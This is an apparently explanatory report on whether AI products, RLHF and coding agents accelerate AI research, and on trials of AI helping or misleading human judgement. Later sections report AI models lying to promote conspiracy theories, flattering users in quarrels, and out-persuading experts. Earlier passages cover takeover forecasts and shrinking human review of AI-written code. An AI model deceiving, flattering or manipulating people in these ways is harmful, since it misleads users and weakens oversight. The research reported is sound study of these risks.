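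Spending has since grown so much that $10 billion is about five days' worth of the $725 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, up from roughly $150 billion in 2023. If ChatGPT's release caused 5 per cent of that increase, it raised spending in 2026 by about $29 billion. That is nearly three times Oliver's figure, but only about 4 per cent of the total. A lasting rise of this size gives a shift of less than four weeks, which is within Christiano's range. If the release caused 20 per cent of the increase, the shift is about 16 weeks, the top of Oliver's range. The later boom doesn't settle the argument, because it might have happened without ChatGPT.

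Christiano thought that people were bound to notice what language models could do by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, which happened on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT came out. If he was right, Oliver's estimate implies that ChatGPT brought general intelligence closer by at least half of those 15 weeks, while Christiano's implies between about a fifteenth and a quarter of them. Laboratories kept working in the meantime, and OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so ChatGPT's popularity cannot have sped up that step.

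### Anthropic and the race

Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety. The company trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and initially used it only for research. Holding the model back did not prevent a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, mainly to avoid being upstaged, according to the press account that Willison relayed.

The commenter who blamed Anthropic for a speedup of three to five months thought that it had probably led OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The commenter argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had no close competitor and could have taken its time over each new feature. The commenter also assumed that releasing a product some months early brings general intelligence forward by at least as many months, because earlier products attract money and talent earlier, and AI then helps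 to develop more AI.

The reply was that releasing a product some months early does not bring general intelligence forward by as many months. The leading developers already had plenty of money, and their research would have continued whether or not the public could use the results. Investment also depends partly on how impressive the models are, and a later ChatGPT would not have made GPT-4 less impressive. An earlier release also gave policymakers an earlier warning, which helps if regulation takes a fixed amount of time. These points seem to count more against the size of the estimate than against its direction. On this view, rivalry does speed up development, but one more company probably makes little difference in a crowded field.

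### Safety that the market pays for

Nielsen sees the history of RLHF as an example of a general pattern. He calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety", meaning that companies pay for it because customers, governments and the press want well-behaved products. It removes problems that would otherwise hold back sales, and so speeds up the development of more powerful systems. But markets do not pay nearly enough for other kinds of safety, such as preventing the spread of cheap and extremely destructive technologies. He fears that this builds up a hidden overhang of dangerous capabilities that institutions will struggle to catch up with, whereas Christiano worried that an overhang would come from holding back alignment work.

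Nielsen also doubts that good behaviour lasts once a technology spreads, because other people can remove a model's restrictions. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents. Restrictions depend on people agreeing about what a model should refuse, whereas developers who just want it to understand the world have a clear target.

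In a postscript, Nielsen responded to the best criticisms he could find. Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and colleague, had pointed out that if a single superintelligence ends up in control of the world, everything depends on its having the right goals. Nielsen stood by his view that companies will pay for alignment anyway, but admitted that the question is complicated. He believes that alignment work has brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that one system will end up in sole control. He offers no complete alternative. He acknowledges that law and democracy improved in the past as people gained more destructive power, but he would not count on this happening fast enough now.

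Nielsen's two main claims are also in tension. If companies will pay for plenty of alignment work anyway, one more researcher hardly changes how safe AI is, and for the same reason hardly changes how fast it develops. The claim that alignment work speeds up AI development applies better to work that companies were not yet paying for. RLHF in 2017 was such a case, since Christiano says his team was working on it before it mattered much commercially. So the early safety researchers probably had more influence, both good and bad, than someone who joins a large alignment team today.

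### Sharing out the credit

Christiano complained that estimates like Oliver's would add up to far more than the total change in AI investment, because investment also depended on the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and much else. The comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contain two replies. One is that if neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each made the whole difference to its existence, so their separate effects add up to twice the total. The other, from Christiano himself, is statistical. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

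For the same reason, adding up the rows of the table would count some effects twice. The guess about Anthropic already includes an earlier release of ChatGPT, and any effect of RLHF on ChatGPT's success is also part of ChatGPT's effect.

A single case can establish that a causal route exists. AlexNet ran on graphics cards built for games, and OpenAI used a method from safety research to make ChatGPT suitable for public use. But a single case can't show how much later the same advance would have come by another route, because we can't rerun history without gamers or RLHF. Comparisons between similar models, or between companies that adopted a method at different times, come closer to testing this, but even the two text-davinci models differed in more than one way.

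Famous cases also exaggerate how much everyday products usually speed up AI progress, because people remember the ones that mattered. Camcorders and digital watches also put millions of chips into people's hands, but nobody discusses how much they sped up progress toward general intelligence.

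## Workplace measurements: do AI assistants speed up AI research?

Coding help is one of the leading everyday uses of AI, and people who build AI also write code. An assistant that repairs an insurer's software could therefore also help a laboratory build the assistant's successor. Estimates of how much investment customers attract leave out this effect. It is easier to measure than most other ways everyday usefulness could speed up AI research, because researchers can time programmers at work and count the tasks they finish.

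### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

An AI researcher's week also goes on reading, planning experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If a share *p* of the work is coding, and an assistant makes coding *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes 30 per cent of research time and becomes three times as fast. Coding then takes 10 per cent of the original total, and the other work still takes 70 per cent. The same research now takes 80 per cent of the original time, so it goes 1.25 times as fast. This calculation is an application of Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

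| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

AI can double the pace of research only if it helps with at least half of the work, however good the help is. The share it helps with may be growing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours. By spring 2026, commercial coding agents could work unaided on tasks of that length.

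Computing power sets a separate limit. Suppose a team can prepare 80 experiments a month and has enough chips to run 100. If it prepares them 25 per cent faster, it uses all its chips, and further gains in coding speed only lengthen the queue. After that the team needs more chips, experiments that use less computing power, or a better choice of which ones to run. AI might help with the last two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

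### Timing programmers

METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, ran the best-known trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large public projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

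The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. They could not tell from experience that it had slowed them down, which is a good reason to doubt the figures that laboratories get by asking their staff. The slowdown result is now dated, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also working on projects that they already knew well and that averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for later models or in other settings.

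METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning group and 4 per cent for the newcomers. The margins of error ran from a 38 per cent reduction in time to a 9 per cent increase for the returning group, and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the newcomers.

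METR does not trust these figures, because by then many programmers did not want to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped more than its estimate suggests, but it can't say how much more.

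A milder form of this problem may have affected the first trial too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had withheld tasks from it that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. As assistants become more useful, it gets harder to find people who will give them up for an experiment.

### Counting what programmers finish

Company records avoid that difficulty, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It measured output by pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they join the main program. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The monthly number per active developer rose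 from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of that rise might have happened anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. The developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows over time.

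The gain was 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, where it was not clearly different from zero. This fits the slowdown METR measured on mature projects. Much of the code for AI experiments is new, so AI researchers may benefit more than METR's volunteers did.

Human review did not keep up with the amount of code being written. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automatic review spread from 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes the company reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

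In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' work through to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

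| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula, if code and human effort carry equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 per cent. More new apps appeared in the app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

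In an AI laboratory, the equivalent of releasing an app is developing a better training method, which involves different steps. A script for a single experiment may need little review and no customers, but it needs chips, and someone has to decide that the experiment is worth running. The shrinking gains in the table are therefore a reason to be cautious about measuring productivity by the amount of code written, but they are a poor guide to the exact speed-up in AI research.

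### What the laboratories report about themselves

None of these studies measured the people who build frontier models, and most of the figures for them come from their employers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how Claude had gone from supplying snippets to writing whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the first version of its coding product, and code output per person had risen eightfold.

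Such figures are weak evidence about the speed of research. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raised programmers' output by only 3.6 per cent. Even if Anthropic's engineers did code eight times as fast, and coding made up 30 per cent of their work, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.36 times.

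Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). This comes closer to measuring research than counting lines of code does, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26 per cent took no human time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The work Claude leads may also matter less than the rest.

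OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people still directed the work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports the objection that AI had not yet fully automated even the smaller research tasks, according to OpenAI's data.

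OpenAI's researchers use AI tools heavily. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But spending is a weak sign of output. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold.

### What outsiders have measured

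METR tested agents on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record set in March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The contest is a fairer test of research than a coding exercise, because contestants have to find ideas that others have missed. The models also started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, so the easy gains were gone.

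*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code published by 224 organisations working on AI. It finds that AI was used in at least 17 per cent of recent pull requests, and the true share is probably higher because much use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for those with signs of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, although the gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed them. Among contributors that the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Part of the speed-up in AI research may therefore come from people reading less of the code, as it did at He's company.

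In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR then carried out the most important outside check, sending people that autumn to study the company's internal data. Noahpinion quotes their conclusion that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration of late 2025, and their guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

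If both figures are right, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and at twice its old pace with it, so AI makes its research about 1.67 times as fast. By the formula, that requires help with at least 40 per cent of the work, which is more than the 30 per cent assumed for coding. But the 80 per cent is a guess, and people outside the company have to take much of the evidence on trust because, as Noahpinion notes, METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own index of AI capability.

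### Can the loop sustain itself?

A speed-up of 1.67 is large, but it does not by itself lead to runaway progress. People use the phrase recursive self-improvement both for any help that AI gives to AI research and for a process that needs no people. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase and define a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips. In their model, this happens if

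*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort, *b* is the gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capability index, and *c* is how strongly that index responds to efficiency. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same capability with less computing power. They set *a* at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Data on past models give a *c* of about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if *b* is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

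The estimate of *b* starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By the time it came out, Anthropic's staff had estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent a point. For the rate to reach 15 per cent a point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

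Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that comes to only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

This helps explain why others sound more sceptical. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham's model puts the shortfall at less than a factor of two using Anthropic's survey, and at a factor of about three to seven using METR's, which overlaps with Naam's range. Naam also stresses diminishing returns. He argued in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration, though METR's work at Anthropic has weakened that point. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

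The other inputs are just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's 9 per cent would exceed it. But the estimate fits the rest of the calculation less well. Together with the usual growth in training compute, tenfold gains imply a rise of about 25 points a year on Epoch's index, and even the best reasoning models have gained only 14. The threshold could also be too low. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than assumed in the model, each unit of effort has achieved less, which raises the threshold.

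The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current figure is rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

A loop that passes the threshold could still slow down. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, and further progress then depends on the other stage. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Noahpinion reports a contrary view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI research is much like mathematics, where persistence on easy gains took AI very quickly from poor arithmetic to a celebrated proof. The comparison with mathematics is weaker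 where progress depends on large experiments, because a proof can be checked without a training run.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a feedback loop that speeds up progress only in abilities useful for AI research, such as optimising code, while other abilities improve at their old pace. Laboratories could then report large efficiency gains without AI improving any faster at everyday work such as writing an insurer's letters. The researchers expect narrow acceleration sooner than broad acceleration, but a narrow system might also discover a way of learning that carries over to other abilities.

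METR's work at Anthropic has changed some forecasts. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety improves. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when the companies first described their internal pace.

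### Does it matter that the tool is for sale?

A laboratory can use a coding agent without selling it. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that both Anthropic and OpenAI aim to automate AI research. They would therefore want such an agent even if nobody else did, and they get it before anyone else does. Willison's best guess is that spending by OpenAI's researchers jumped in late July because they had gained access to the model the company released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

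Running the agents privately would be affordable. At $600 per researcher per day, agents for 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would cost $150 million, while OpenAI took in $10 billion in one quarter. Developing the models costs far more, and customers help pay for it. Cunningham's basic calculation leaves out the loop in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, so sales strengthen the process more than the comparison of 9 and 15 per cent suggests.

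Selling the tool also makes it available to people who could not have built it, including smaller AI developers, who may catch up, and academics and safety researchers, who may get more done. The leading laboratories gain much less from a rival's product because they already have their own agents.

The comparison of four products included an assumption that an extra coding assistant would bring the frontier four weeks closer. Suppose every laboratory already codes three times as fast with its own tools, and coding is 30 per cent of the work. A new assistant that raised this to 3.3 times would speed up research by about 1 per cent, or four days over a year. To gain four weeks in a year, it would have to raise the figure to seven times. Both results depend on having enough chips for the extra experiments. An ordinary new assistant therefore does little to speed up research by making coding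 faster, but a laboratory's best private agent could speed it up a great deal before any customer sees it.

Rules about sales would not cover that private use. Researchers including Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies, InfoCom reports. They would also require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast they are progressing, how they divide their research spending and when they let AI make high-stakes research decisions.

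## Controlled experiments: do AI tools improve people's judgement?

Auditors inside AI companies, and the legislators who read their reports, have to judge evidence that few outsiders understand. AI might help them, as Forethought hopes. The claim is that better information processing makes individuals and groups wiser, and that wiser people handle dangerous technology better. If so, some of the benefits people now get from AI also lower existential risk.

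Researchers have measured several parts of wisdom (accurate beliefs, fair agreement, good forecasts and the skill to judge things without help), but nobody can measure it as a whole. In most of the trials below, researchers randomly assigned people to use AI or do something else, so the AI probably caused any difference between the groups. None of the trials tested decisions about dangerous technology.

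### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had mostly failed, partly because few people know enough to answer every version of every theory.

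A model debating an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of published rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested theories about two events too recent to have such a record, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, they recruited adults who suspected a conspiracy, 472 for the first and 1,042 for the second. Some debated their theory with a model, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted with a model about something else. On a scale of 0 to 100, the debate lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat and about 6 points more than the list.

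The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the model's replies included less evidence than they do against old conspiracy theories, and more questions and advice to wait for reliable information. The replies lowered belief in a plot but did not raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one yet.

Results are mixed on whether debating one event with the model makes people more careful about rumours of the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. People who had debated the first event with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, 872 participants answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the earlier debate had no detectable effect on their beliefs about it. Those who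 had debated the model scored 3.3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The church result deserves more weight than the Trump one because Costello and his co-authors had fixed its analysis in advance.

### Helping groups agree

In the best-known experiment on agreement, from 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public question. One language model drafts group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the most promising draft, and the system revises it.

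*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) puts the sample at 5,734 British residents, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's. That margin is modest, and the effect on the groups may matter more. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the groups were less divided afterwards, so some people had changed their minds. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, but the revised drafts gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

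Political theorists have objected to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a machine that searches for the most widely acceptable wording may get in the way of real argument. A practical worry is that the experiment measured whether people endorsed a statement, not whether it was right, and a group can agree on a poor plan.

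Later work has encountered the limits of human participation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people who stay out of a discussion have less chance to be influenced by it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a second study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If AI ran a public assembly on AI policy, many of the critics it most needed to hear might therefore stay away.

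### Forecasting with AI's help

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16. If it doesn't, the confident forecaster scores 0.81.

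*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites a trial in which 991 people made forecasts. Those with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that accuracy improved even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident, and that the trial could not show why. People may have used the assistant's facts and ignored its confidence, or they may have thought harder because they had something to argue with. They had the assistant while making their forecasts, so the trial does not show that anyone became better at forecasting without it.

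GPT-4 Turbo was much weaker than the systems of 2026. In July of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Nine months earlier, the best model on that benchmark had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). If AI now forecasts as well as the best people, most users would do better to copy its answer than to combine it with their own. That might improve their decisions without improving their judgement.

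The claim of parity is contested, for these reasons:

- The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the Institute relies on a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models. It planned to collect fresh ones in autumn 2026.
- Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome.
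- Some systems may be copying. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on a prediction market for some questions, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 entrants in August and found none that reliably beat the price. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't either, so these questions may be a poor test of anyone's independent judgement.

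Live contests are harder to win by copying or by remembering the outcome. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Metaculus held four quarterly comparisons between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots. The humans led every time, though one lead was within the margin of error. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results. These successes are still the most recent evidence, and they make it hard to maintain that the best humans are well ahead.

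A minister considering a licensing rule wants to know whether it would make an AI accident less likely, which is harder to predict than whether an accident will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions of this kind about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts cited in the article expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Questions about cause are harder still, because a rule may be introduced in years that are dangerous for other reasons.

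### Out-arguing the experts

An AI that can correct people's beliefs can also push them towards whatever its owner wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a chat about something non-political.

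| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | – | about 9.7 points |
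| AI without those limits | – | 13.9 points |

The best-performing humans could win £1,000. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent eight paid hours researching them. Before their second attempt, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This practice narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it.

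Only slowing the AI down removed its lead. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when limited. Persuaders who made more claims, whether human or AI, changed more minds. Accuracy hardly seemed to matter. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

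In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the policies again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation is therefore a weak way to control opinion, but many people now talk to chatbots every day, and nobody has run the experiment with hundreds of conversations per person.

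### Why one ability serves both sides

Debunking and persuasion seem to work the same way. When researchers varied the instructions behind the conspiracy dialogues, the effect depended on the supply of relevant facts and evidence. A person cannot check thirty claims mid-conversation, so false claims may persuade nearly as well as true ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. In most versions of the experiment, the model was allowed to lie. An automatic fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

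| Model | Belief after it argued against the theory | Belief after it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| GPT-4o as sold | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 points | +23.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 points | +16.1 points |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 points | +20.9 points |

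The ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-4o made hardly any difference. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the harm by about two-thirds and left the benefit almost intact. Trying to defend the theory with accurate facts sometimes led the model to argue against it. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a conspiracy theory when asked to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

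Debunking also had some advantages that average belief does not capture. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people more sceptical than they were at the start. People were also much more willing to share a post against a conspiracy theory after a debunking than to share one in favour after being misled, perhaps because spreading a falsehood can hurt their reputation. However, these were mock posts, and people may not receive a correction in real life.

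Accuracy is also an incomplete safeguard. The model that had to use true facts still raised belief a little, because it could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, which a fact-checker examining each sentence would not catch.

### Answers that flatter

People often ask chatbots about quarrels, and good advice may include telling them they were partly at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments, with about 1,600 people in total, comparing a model that took the user's side with one that did not. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. Those who read the flattering reply were 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In the second, participants discussed conflicts from their own lives in a live chat, and the reduction was 10 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is the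 better guide because the live chat is closer to ordinary use.

The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why users felt less need to make amends. The experiments recorded users' stated intentions immediately after they read the replies, so they do not show whether anyone's relationships got worse.

Participants rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Because they did not experience the effect as harm, they had little reason to avoid it.

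### What people can still do alone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. Everyone then got three more problems to do without AI. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked without it from the start solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

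That gap is probably too large, because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the unaided group but only six from the AI group, where weak participants could ask for the answers. In the second trial, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. Among the 585 who remained, the gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

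How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second trial, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the unaided group. People chose how to use the AI, though, so those who asked for hints may simply have been keener to learn. The test also came within minutes, and nobody lost money by giving up.

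A trial with programmers is more directly relevant to AI safety, because somebody has to check the code that AI writes. Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools and gave half of the programmers an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent, while the other group averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

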